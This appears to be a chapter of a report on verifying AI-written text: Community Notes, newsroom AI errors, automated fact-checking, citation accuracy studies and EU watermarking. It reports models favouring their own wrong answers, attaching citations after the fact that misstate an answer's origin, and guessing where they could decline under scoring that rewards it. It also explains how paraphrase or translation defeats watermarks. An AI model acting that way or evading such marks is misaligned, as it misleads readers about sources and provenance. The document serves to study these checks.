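On X, volunteers decide which machine-written text the public sees. Its Community Notes programme adds short notes, usually with links, to posts that may mislead. Contributors propose notes and rate each other's, and a note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. An algorithm works out each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and in practice these viewpoints roughly match the political left and right.

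Since September 2025, anyone whose program passes some basic quality tests has been able to submit AI-written notes to Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement, in which people and models both write notes but only people rate them. Raters can see which notes AI wrote.

The team that runs Community Notes built the most productive of these programs, the Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that it wrote 52 per cent of the notes shown publicly in four weeks of June 2026. Most of the notes it drafts are never shown. In those weeks, the largest of its feeds supplied 682,889 posts that users had questioned in some way. A filter kept the 116,649 most likely to get a note. Two Grok models then looked for evidence and drafted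 notes on 76,787 posts, declining when a post seemed accurate or they could not find good enough sources. Notes on 8,981 posts passed further automated checks, and raters approved notes on 946 of those, about one in ten.

The other notes were not necessarily wrong, because a note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear and many never get them. The program also deletes its own notes when the early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three, to save the volunteers' time. It compares well with people, whose notes had a success rate of 10.4 per cent even when Miller and colleagues left out most of those with too few ratings. People still cover subjects that the AI writers miss. Of the posts that received a public note, 30 per cent had no note from any AI writer, not even a rejected one.

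Miller and colleagues work for the company, but outside researchers also found that raters like AI-written notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, and the advantage shrank towards both political extremes. A smaller share of the AI notes reached the public (13 per cent against 18), but they tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

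These results concern helpfulness, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Raters who were at least partly critical of a note could give reasons. They marked AI notes as incorrect in 24 per cent of these ratings and human notes in 23 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI notes did better on sourcing and neutral language, but raters more often marked them as unnecessary (37 per cent of critical ratings, compared with 26 per cent for human notes). The model had often taken a joke or an opinion literally. Automated checks that compare a note with its sources would miss this fault, because the note may be accurate.

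Voting uses a lot of human attention. The notes in Li and Bakker's test received an average of 37 ratings each. Even at the minimum of ten ratings per answer, the imaginary assistant with 10 million answers a day would need 100 million ratings a day, and volunteers would have to read other people's private chats to provide them. Voting makes more sense for a modest number of public texts that many people see, which might include the most common search summaries.

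### Editors who did not check

CNET's editors were supposed to check the personal finance articles that a program began drafting for the site in November 2022. One article said that a $10,000 deposit at 3 per cent interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, when it would earn $300. After the news site Futurism drew attention to the mistakes, CNET reviewed all 77 articles. The editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that in a few articles with copied phrases, either the plagiarism checker had missed them or the editor had not used it properly. An editor could have caught the interest error by doing the sum, but fluent text gives a busy editor few reasons to stop and check.

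The Chicago Sun-Times published a reading list of mostly imaginary books. The freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, the syndication company or the newspaper could have looked up the titles. The newspaper relied on its supplier, and Buscaglia said he normally checked what AI gave him but had not done so this time. The more organisations handle a text, the easier it becomes for each to assume that another has checked it.

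*AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the trade magazine Press Gazette, includes a case in which the New York Times presented an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a direct quotation from him. A reporter is responsible for the accuracy of a quotation, and the obvious check is to find the speech or interview it came from. Someone who reads only the finished article cannot tell a good paraphrase in quotation marks from Poilievre's actual words.

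The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-written column by an author who did not exist. Its editors suspected nothing until an invoice arrived in a different name. Wired magazine caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard the same way in 2025. The Free Press editors had assessed the column but assumed its author was real. That assumption used to be fairly safe, because a person had to do the work of writing a publishable column. Now, phoning a new contributor may be more useful than reading the copy again.

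These newsrooms all had editors, but they needed someone to do a specific job, such as looking up the book titles or finding the recording of the speech. A reviewer told to "review" an article can easily satisfy that instruction by reading it. If she is told to open every source and find the words that support each claim, she at least knows when she has skipped that work, and her editor can ask to see the passages.

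### What software can check

Software can check every answer within seconds, which no group of people can do. The European Commission does not accept these checks as human review, but they may still prevent errors.

In one common method, a program splits an answer into claims that can each be true or false. For example, "The museum opened in 1931 and is free on Mondays" becomes two claims. The program then looks for sources on each claim and checks whether they support it, contradict it or do not address it. The service can then delete the unsupported claims or have the model rewrite the answer.

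OpenAI used a checker of this kind, with web access, to measure errors in GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people who judged the same claims agreed with the checker 75 per cent of the time. When OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements, they found that the checker tended to catch more errors than the people had. This was the company's own test, but it suggests that human judgment is an imperfect standard for measuring a checker.

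Small error rates add up over a long answer. If a checker wrongly objects to one true claim in 20, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 20 true claims has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A service that blocked every answer with an objection would block most accurate answers of this length, so it has to tolerate some doubtful claims or spend more time on each objection.

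A false claim can also have a source. The AI Overview that named the winner of a boxing match before it took place would have passed a check that only looked for a supporting source, because a satirical post supported it. The checker also has to assess whether the source is reliable and concerns the same thing. The Community Writer does some of this by comparing pictures of the post with pictures of the cited pages. For a note about an old photograph used out of context, the source must show exactly the same photograph.

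A second model can judge a text as a whole. The Community Writer uses a version of Grok, trained on earlier notes and ratings, to predict whether people will find a draft helpful. Another check gives a model the program's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures, and rejects drafts that repeat an earlier mistake. Even after these checks, human raters approved notes on only about one in ten posts.

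Language models used to judge text can rate their own output too highly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and computer code, where answers could be verified. The stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But models also tended to favour their own answers when they were wrong, and the stronger models did this more. Making the models reason at length before judging reduced the problem.

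Checking text with a different company's model helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

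A second check catches fewer errors when the checker shares the writer's mistaken beliefs. Suppose again that 2 per cent of answers are wrong. If the checker misses one error in ten, 0.2 per cent of answers reach readers with a mistake. If half of the errors come from beliefs the checker shares, and it misses all of those, the figure rises to 1.1 per cent. The Community Writer runs this risk because its writers and its main judge are all Grok models, although people vote on the results. Grokipedia runs it too, because Grok approves its own edits there.

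Models can also share an error because they rely on the same evidence. In Li and Bakker's system, Grok searched for information and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and what to put in it. If Grok had missed an important source, GPT-5-mini could not have detected the omission. A checker should therefore do its own search instead of rereading what the writer found.

An assistant can also decline to answer when the evidence is poor. Li and Bakker's writer turned down 29 per cent of posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone and another 7 per cent for lack of evidence. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of AI discourage chatbots from declining, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses will therefore score better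 than one that declines to answer.

One proposal is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how sure it needs to be before answering. A correct answer earns one point, declining earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the required confidence. At 90 per cent, the penalty is nine points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would then lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should decline. With a 95 per cent chance, it would gain half a point on average.

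In its summary of the paper, OpenAI compares two of its 2025 models on difficult factual questions. One almost never declined to answer and got 75 per cent of the questions wrong. The other declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong. They answered 24 and 22 per cent correctly, so in this case declining prevented many errors and lost few correct answers. Declining doesn't prevent errors when the model is sure of a wrong answer.

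### Choosing a check for each risk

| Check | What it is good at catching | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads everything | Errors that the reviewer takes the trouble to look up | Plausible errors, when the reviewer only reads |
| A person reads a random sample | A rise in the overall error rate | Almost every individual error |
| A person reads the risky part | Serious errors on subjects that staff expected to cause harm | Errors on subjects that nobody thought risky |
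| Reviewers hold edits by untrusted contributors | Vandalism and obvious mistakes | Subtle falsehoods, and anything by trusted contributors |
| Volunteers vote | Slanted, badly sourced or unnecessary text | Mistakes that people on both sides believe |
| Software compares claims with sources | Invented facts and citations | Errors in the sources, and important omissions |
| A second model judges the text | Errors that only the writer makes | Errors that both models make |
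| The assistant declines when unsure | Guesses | Mistakes made with confidence |

The strongest arrangement for a site with fixed pages is probably to have software mark the claims that seem unsupported, then have a person check each page against its sources. Wikipedia's experience suggests that such a site should publish no faster than its reviewers can work. A chatbot company cannot have a person check every private answer, but it can run automated checks on all of them, let the assistant decline more often, and keep its reviewers for the most dangerous subjects and a random sample.

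The sample should come from answers that the automated checker has approved, because these include any mistakes that the writing model and the checker share. In the invented example, 63 people could read 10,000 approved answers a day. They would find about 20 bad answers if the two models made errors independently and about 110 if the models shared half their errors, so the company could tell within a day or so how much the checker was helping.

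## Attaching sources that readers can check

A company that cannot check every answer can at least show where each statement came from, so that readers can check it themselves. Journalists and Wikipedia's volunteers have long done this with attributions and footnotes. AI assistants now do something that looks much the same, putting small numbers or labelled links after their sentences.

### What a source does for a stranger

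Attribution lets readers test a claim without trusting the writer. If a newspaper reports that a council will close two libraries, "according to the minutes of its March meeting", a reader can look up the minutes. If it attributes the news to "a source close to the council", she has to trust the newspaper. Even a name may not help. The Telegraph named the couple who could not afford five holidays, but Ian Fraser could find no trace of them.

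Wikipedia relies on sources more heavily than newspapers do, because its readers have no particular reason to trust a volunteer who may be anonymous. Under its verifiability policy, editors may add only what a reliable source has already published, however sure they are that something is true. They must footnote quotations and any statement that someone has challenged or probably will. The source must contain the information explicitly, so an editor may not infer it by combining two sources.

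Whoever adds or restores a statement has to supply the source. Anyone else can delete an unsourced statement, or tag it "citation needed" to give others time to find a source. An editor can tag a footnote "failed verification" if its source does not support the sentence. Volunteers should immediately delete damaging claims about living people that lack a good source.

Attaching sources doesn't guarantee that an article is true. Sources can be wrong, and some are hard to get because the policy accepts paywalled newspapers and documents held in a single archive. But not every reader has to check them, since one who finds an error can correct the article for everyone.

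### Where an assistant's links come from

Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this "generate-then-retrieve". In a variation, the system retrieves pages and writes an answer from them, then runs a separate search for sources to cite. The links lead to real pages because a search found them, but the system did not use those pages to write the answer.

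Other systems give the model a numbered list of retrieved pages and have it put a number after each sentence as it writes. Every number on the list refers to a real page, but the model can easily choose the wrong one, since it chooses numbers the same way it chooses words.

A model can also write a reference from memory. Early versions of ChatGPT, which could not search the web, often invented titles and authors this way. Invented references are now less common, but they still occur. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When the assistants searched the web, at most about 5 per cent of the addresses they cited came from outside the search results, and 1 to 2 per cent of all cited addresses were invented.

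The most precise systems tie each statement to an exact passage. Anthropic's Citations feature, which developers can use with documents they supply, divides the documents into sentences. The model indicates which sentences it is relying on, and the software copies them from the document, so the quotation is genuine. A reader can then compare two sentences instead of searching a long page. The passage may still fail to support the statement, and the citation doesn't show whether another page of the same document contradicts it. Some links in Google's AI Overviews similarly include a snippet of the cited page's text so that the browser can jump to it.

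Many answers have no links, often because the model did not search. Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models through their developer interfaces. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14 per cent of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83 per cent. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that OpenAI's smaller gpt-5.4-mini searched for about half of 380 requests. When it did not search, its answers still averaged over 1,300 characters but had no citations.

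The number of links counted varies widely between studies, so any single figure should be treated with care. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected answers from June to September 2026 and found no citations in 31 per cent of answers from ChatGPT, 16 per cent from Gemini and 96 per cent from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Yet *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which asked about politics, health and the environment, counted an average of 7.9 sources in each Perplexity response. Results depend on which questions researchers ask and how they access the service. In *Sources of Truth*, gpt-5.4-mini cited 21 different websites in English through the developer interface, while the ChatGPT product cited 641.

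### Counting what the links support

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia and introduced the two measures that researchers now commonly use. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual sentences that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

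Suppose an answer about a bridge has ten factual sentences and ten citations. Five of the sentences have one citation each, to a page that fully supports them. A sixth gives the bridge's opening date and its cost, and cites one page for each. Both citations count because the two pages together support the whole sentence. Three more sentences each cite a page that does not support them, and the last has no citation. Six of the ten sentences are supported, so recall is 60 per cent. Seven of the ten citations help support their sentences, so precision is 70 per cent.

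A service could raise either measure by neglecting the other. If the answer had only one citation, and it was correct, precision would be 100 per cent and recall 10 per cent. If every sentence linked to hundreds of pages, recall might be high, but most of the links would be useless.

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023, and 34 people judged the results. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The engines whose answers seemed most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because some engines copied or closely paraphrased their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

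Their standard is stricter than Wikipedia's in requiring a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic". Wikipedia requires footnotes only for quotations and for things people might dispute, so a respectable Wikipedia article could score well below 100 per cent on recall. Neither measure tests whether the source is right, so even a link to a satirical post can earn credit.

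### The Tow Center's test

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave AI search tools a simpler task in February 2025. Its researchers copied a passage from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They gave the passages to eight tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

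Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, found that the AI search tools answered more than 60 per cent of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37 per cent wrong and Grok 3 got 94 per cent wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, but expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Across 200 queries, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages, and it often invented a link even when it had identified the right article.

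Agreements between publishers and AI companies did not reliably improve citations. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten passages and gave no link for it. Perplexity Pro cited copies on other websites for three of ten passages from the Texas Tribune, a Perplexity partner.

The researchers acknowledged that few people use these tools to trace quotations, and they ran each query only once. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, so the tools should sometimes have declined to answer. Tracing a passage also differs from citing a page the tool has just read, and the results do not give recall or precision. The results do show that tools in early 2025 readily supplied sources they had not found. Invented links seem much less common now, judging by the rate of 1 to 2 per cent in Amani and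 colleagues' study, although that study measured ordinary conversations.

### What newer tests found

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google and checked the resulting Overviews with HallOumi, a model that compares statements with sources. Their results look far worse than those of Xu and colleagues, who tested Overviews that spring, but the two studies defined support differently, as did those of Liu and Amani.

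| Study | What it tested | What counted as support | Share with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Four AI search engines | The sentence's own citations | 51.5% of sentences |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | AI Overviews on trending searches | Any page that the Overview cited | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues, 2026 | AI Overviews on health | The pages cited for that statement | About 57% of cited statements |
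| Amani and colleagues, 2026 | Four chatbots that had searched the web | The citations just after the claim | 30–46% of claims |

The 89 and 57 per cent figures both describe AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of them on sport, while the health questions averaged 44 words and often called for a detailed answer. The studies also used different checking models. Perhaps most importantly, Xu and colleagues gave credit if any page cited anywhere in the Overview supported a claim. This fairly tests whether the sources support the text, but a reader who clicks the link beside a sentence may land on a page that doesn't support it.

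HallOumi was stricter than the people who checked a sample of its verdicts, so Agnoli and colleagues raised their estimate from 47 to 57 per cent, with a margin of roughly 12 points either way. Both figures leave out factual statements with no citation, which made up about a fifth of all statements in the Overviews. Recall is roughly 40 per cent if these are counted as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues would count them, and if statements whose pages could not all be read are left out. In one case, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

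Overviews were also less likely to have sources on high-risk questions, where readers most needed them. Agnoli and colleagues found no sources in 17.6 per cent of Overviews on these questions, which included possible emergencies, compared with 6.4 per cent on low-risk ones.

Amani and colleagues found a failure that should be easier to fix, because the company already had the source but did not show it to the reader. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 per cent of claims were supported only by pages that the assistant had found but not cited. On a five-point scale, these claims were almost as accurate as the properly cited ones (3.33 against 3.47 for ChatGPT), while claims with no support scored 2.84.

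Tools that spend longer on research can do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a test in which the cited page supported the claim for 78 per cent of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent of those from Claude with search. But in another test it summarises, the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality.

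More accurate answers do not necessarily have better citations. Oumi, the start-up that makes HallOumi, ran more than 4,000 difficult factual queries through Google. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 per cent. If Oumi's checker is as strict as the one that Agnoli and colleagues tested, both figures are probably too high, though this would not obviously explain the increase.

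Readers also have good reason not to take links as a mark of quality. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that GPT-5 cited something in 98 per cent of its answers about news and was right 85 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited something in 85 per cent and was right 94 per cent of the time. The comparison covered only six models, so it cannot rule out a connection between citing sources and being right.

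Agnoli and colleagues compared their Overviews with criteria that doctors had written, and found no relation between how well the citations supported an answer and how accurate and complete it was. Amani and colleagues found that supported claims were more accurate, but the two findings may be compatible, because most of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost were for leaving something out. A reader could open every source, find that every sentence matched, and still not learn which symptom meant going to hospital, because the answer had left out that warning.

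### Links added after the fact

A link can support a sentence and still misrepresent where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model may have drawn the answer from the page it cites, or it may have generated the answer from its training and then matched it to a page that agreed. Readers see the same sentence and link in both cases.

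Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited page and the page both supports the statement and influenced it. Precision measures only whether the page supports the statement. To test for influence, researchers have to change what the model reads and see what happens to the citation.

They did this with Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another page and asked the question again. A bare phrase should not make a page worth citing. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered page in 12 per cent of cases when the page was chosen at random, and in 57 per cent when it was a relevant page that the model had not cited before.

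*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with smaller open models. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, a model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then pasted the words "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, although the article on Ledger was still available.

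Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model would have cited the altered page without the planted words. When the page was one that the model already cited for another sentence, the model cited it 79 to 90 per cent of the time with the planted words and every time without them, so the high rate is not evidence that the words worked. A fairer test used relevant pages that the model had not cited for the sentence. The planted words then attracted the citation for 9 to 15 per cent of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages. Different models and ways of counting probably account for much of the gap with Wallat's 57 per cent.

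These experiments show that some citations depend on matching words rather than meaning. They do not show directly how the model wrote its original answer, and they did not include the large commercial assistants of 2026. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models trained further with rewards for correct answers. These were no more faithful than the model they started from, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as answers improve.

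A reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany needs a page that supports the sentence, whether or not the answer came from that page. The answer's origin matters more when something goes wrong. If a newspaper corrects an article that an assistant cites, the company might expect the assistant's answer to change too, but it may stay the same if it came from the model's training. A model that looks for support after generating an answer may also pass over pages that contradict it. Journalists sometimes do this as well, but an editor can ask a reporter when she found her source and what else she read.

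Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation. A visible note that a sentence has no source would be more useful than a blank, since readers may assume that the next link covers an unmarked sentence. A company can also add a sentence to its model's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tried this with AI-Q, a system that writes research reports. Recall rose by about 5 per cent and precision also improved, with no significant loss of quality. The gain is modest, but the change takes very little effort.

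### Weak and circular sources

An accurate citation can still lead to an unreliable page. YouTube was the most cited website in the Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected, with 5.5 per cent of links, followed by Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram. Even so, they found that the cited websites were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results. For health, however, Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often than ordinary results did, and hospitals and government health services less often.

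Both findings may be right. Xu and colleagues used credibility scores for whole websites, which covered only 60 per cent of the links in Overviews and often left out social media and companies' own sites. Agnoli and colleagues looked at individual pages and asked, for example, whether each named a qualified author and disclosed who paid for it. The differences they found were small. Neither study checked whether the pages were accurate.

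Some sources have an interest in what the answer says. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, 64 per cent of ChatGPT's citations went to providers' own websites, while 83 per cent of Gemini's went to third parties. Wikipedia lets editors cite a company's website for facts about that company if the material is not unduly self-serving. A company's website is a good source for its opening hours but a poor one for the quality of its service, and an assistant that cites it for both may still have perfect citation precision.

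Circular sourcing is harder to spot. Wikipedia tells its editors not to cite Wikipedia, websites that copy it or publications that rely on it, because the encyclopedia would then be supporting itself. AI Overviews cite Wikipedia, which can be useful if the reader follows the footnotes there. But suppose an assistant invents a date for a battle and a travel website publishes the answer as an article. Another assistant can then find the article and cite it for the date. The page exists and supports the sentence, so the citation counts in full towards both recall and precision.

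More links would not necessarily help. Three websites might have taken the date from the same chatbot, or one might have republished another's article, as Yahoo News did with a USA Today article that ChatGPT cited in the Tow Center's test. Wikipedia asks for multiple high-quality sources for exceptional claims, but an assistant that only counts pages can mistake copies for independent confirmation. A machine-written encyclopedia such as Grokipedia poses a particular risk because it has footnotes and looks as if somebody has already checked its claims.

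Wikipedia's policy prefers sources with a professional structure for checking facts. Assistants could apply a similar test by giving more weight to websites that name an editor and publish corrections. This is better than trying to exclude machine-written pages, because detectors make mistakes and people also publish plenty of nonsense. Assistants would then be relying on the websites' editorial oversight, which is reasonable as long as the websites still have some.

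### Do readers open the links?

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on an Ipsos poll of 1,000 people in the UK, commissioned by the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body. Only 26 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one link to a media site in an answer. The figure was 34 per cent for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37 per cent for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

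The trade body's members lose money when people do not click, so it has an interest in publicising low figures. People may also overstate how often they would check a source. The survey asked only about media links, and people may click those to read more rather than to check a claim.

Studies of behaviour support this. Agnoli and colleagues cite an analysis by the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, which found that people who see an Overview click fewer ordinary results and rarely check the Overview against its sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent without making people more satisfied with their searches. The experiment measured lost visits to websites rather than failed attempts to check, but a person who never leaves the search page cannot have verified much.

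Links can still persuade people who do not open them. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations. Some of that extra trust is undeserved, because the cited page often does not support the sentence.

Readers' trust in an answer also depends on how much they trust the source it cites. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports from the same Ipsos survey that more than 90 per cent of people trusted an answer if they completely trusted its source. This fell to about 25 per cent for a source they felt neutral about and 10 per cent for one they completely distrusted. The result also suits the publishers, who want AI companies to value their names. If it is right, a chatbot gains credibility when it wrongly attributes a claim to a trusted newspaper.

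Checking an answer's sources takes much longer than reading the answer. The health Overviews averaged 283 words, which most people can read in a minute or two, and those with sources cited an average of 8.5. If it took two minutes to open each page and find the relevant passage, checking them all would take 17 minutes. Few people will do that when the main appeal of the answer is that they don't have to read the pages. They might check one surprising sentence, especially if the link takes them straight to the passage, but they have no reason to check a mistake that seems plausible.

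Citations shift rather little of the editor's work to readers. They give a motivated reader a valuable way to test a doubtful claim, which an answer without links cannot offer. But they do not ensure that anyone tests it, and they do not help readers find what the answer left out. A company should count its links as a check only if it has opened them, by hand or with software, and measured how many support the text.

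Wikipedia's readers probably do not open many footnotes either. But a reader who finds a footnote that does not support its sentence can delete the sentence, and later readers will not see it. A reader who finds the same fault in an AI Overview can ignore the answer, but the next person to search may get it again with the same link.

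## Labelling machine-written text and keeping a record of it

If someone reads an AI Overview on Tuesday and complains about it on Friday, Google needs a record of what the summary said on Tuesday. The "AI Overview" label shows that software wrote the summary but does not preserve its wording.

### Bylines and AI labels

A newspaper article usually starts with information about its origin. The byline names the reporter, so readers can look up her other work or ask her editor how she knows what she reported. The dateline gives the place where she gathered the news, so readers can tell whether she was near the events she describes.

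An AI label describes the tool but not the person, and it can cover very different uses. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) complains that "AI was used" could mean that a model corrected the spelling or that it shaped the whole argument. He proposes that academic authors state separately what the model generated, how a person evaluated it, and whether prompts and drafts survive. They could do this for single paragraphs. This much detail suits a scientific article better than a weather report, but a newspaper could at least distinguish articles translated by AI from those generated by it.

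Publishers have a reason to disclose as little as possible about their use of AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* cites a Pew survey in which 56 per cent of Americans said they would feel less confident about a news article if they knew AI had written it.

The same study measured how much newspapers disclose. The researchers collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector based on wording typical of language models. Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent of the articles AI-generated and 3.9 per cent a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9 per cent in all. This total was 9.3 per cent at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones.

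The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven disclosed any use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use, 12 allowed it and two banned it.

False alarms probably account for little of the 9 per cent. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. At that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 articles, and it flagged about 17,000. A comparison with another detector, GPTZero, gives more reason for caution. GPTZero's labels matched Pangram's for 98 per cent of a sample of articles that Pangram labelled human, but for only 78 per cent of those that Pangram flagged. This may be because the two programs classify mixed articles differently. Pangram's developers also helped write the study.

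A flag from Pangram is much weaker evidence against an individual reporter. It does not show whether a model drafted a mixed article or polished it. One article that Pangram classified as human-written contained a quotation that a source had apparently written with AI.

### The EU's marking duty

Visible labels depend on publishers' honesty, so Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act also requires AI providers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, before any publisher gets the text. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems introduced to the EU market since 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December.

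The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, describes how to label machine-written text. Independent experts led the drafting, and signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply. The Commission says that others must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission's list did not include xAI. Another section covers deployers' visible labels and the exception for human-reviewed text. Its 219 signatories include the Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min.

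According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the Code requires a watermark only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Many chatbot answers are shorter than that, so Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, slightly overstated the rule when he told French readers on 1 December that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to "sign" everything they produced from the next day.

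The Code also leaves out an earlier plan to make deployers distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" text. It instead offers three optional icons: one for fully generated content, one for modified content, and a basic one that readers can open for more detail. In tests, icons that included a word such as "modified" were easier to notice and understand.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". Either "overcast" or "grey" would do, and the software normally chooses between them using a random number. With a watermark, it chooses using a secret key and the few preceding words. The result still looks random to readers,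 but anyone with the key can check whether the words fit the pattern.

In a simplified version, the key gives each possible token a random-looking score of 0 or 1, which changes with the three preceding tokens. The software draws two candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and uses the one with the higher score.

In text written by a person, about half the tokens will score 1. When the software chooses between two different candidates, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. If the candidates differ at half the positions, 62.5 per cent of tokens in the marked text will score 1.

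In a passage of 200 tokens, that makes 125 ones instead of 100. A detector that reports a watermark at 117 ones or more would catch 89 per cent of marked passages and wrongly flag about 1 per cent of unmarked passages. With only 50 tokens, the expected surplus is about six, and a detector with a similar rate of false alarms would catch only a quarter of marked passages.

Each score depends on four tokens, so editing any one of them can change the score. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 32 per cent of positions (0.75⁴) keep all four. The expected number of ones falls to 108, and the detector catches 11 per cent of passages. If the text is translated by a person, or by a program that adds no mark of its own, every word changes and the pattern disappears.

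OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain, with similar results. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that textGrain catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In a separate test of the EU's 24 official languages, OpenAI detected 69 per cent of Spanish texts but only 42 per cent of Romanian ones, before it strengthened the watermark in languages where detection was weaker. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that no widely accepted benchmarks exist yet, so companies will at first rely on their own tests.

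The watermark is also weakest in some of the text that most needs checking. Anthropic notes that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the software has no choice of words in which to hide a pattern. It would have similarly few choices in a table of doses or election dates.

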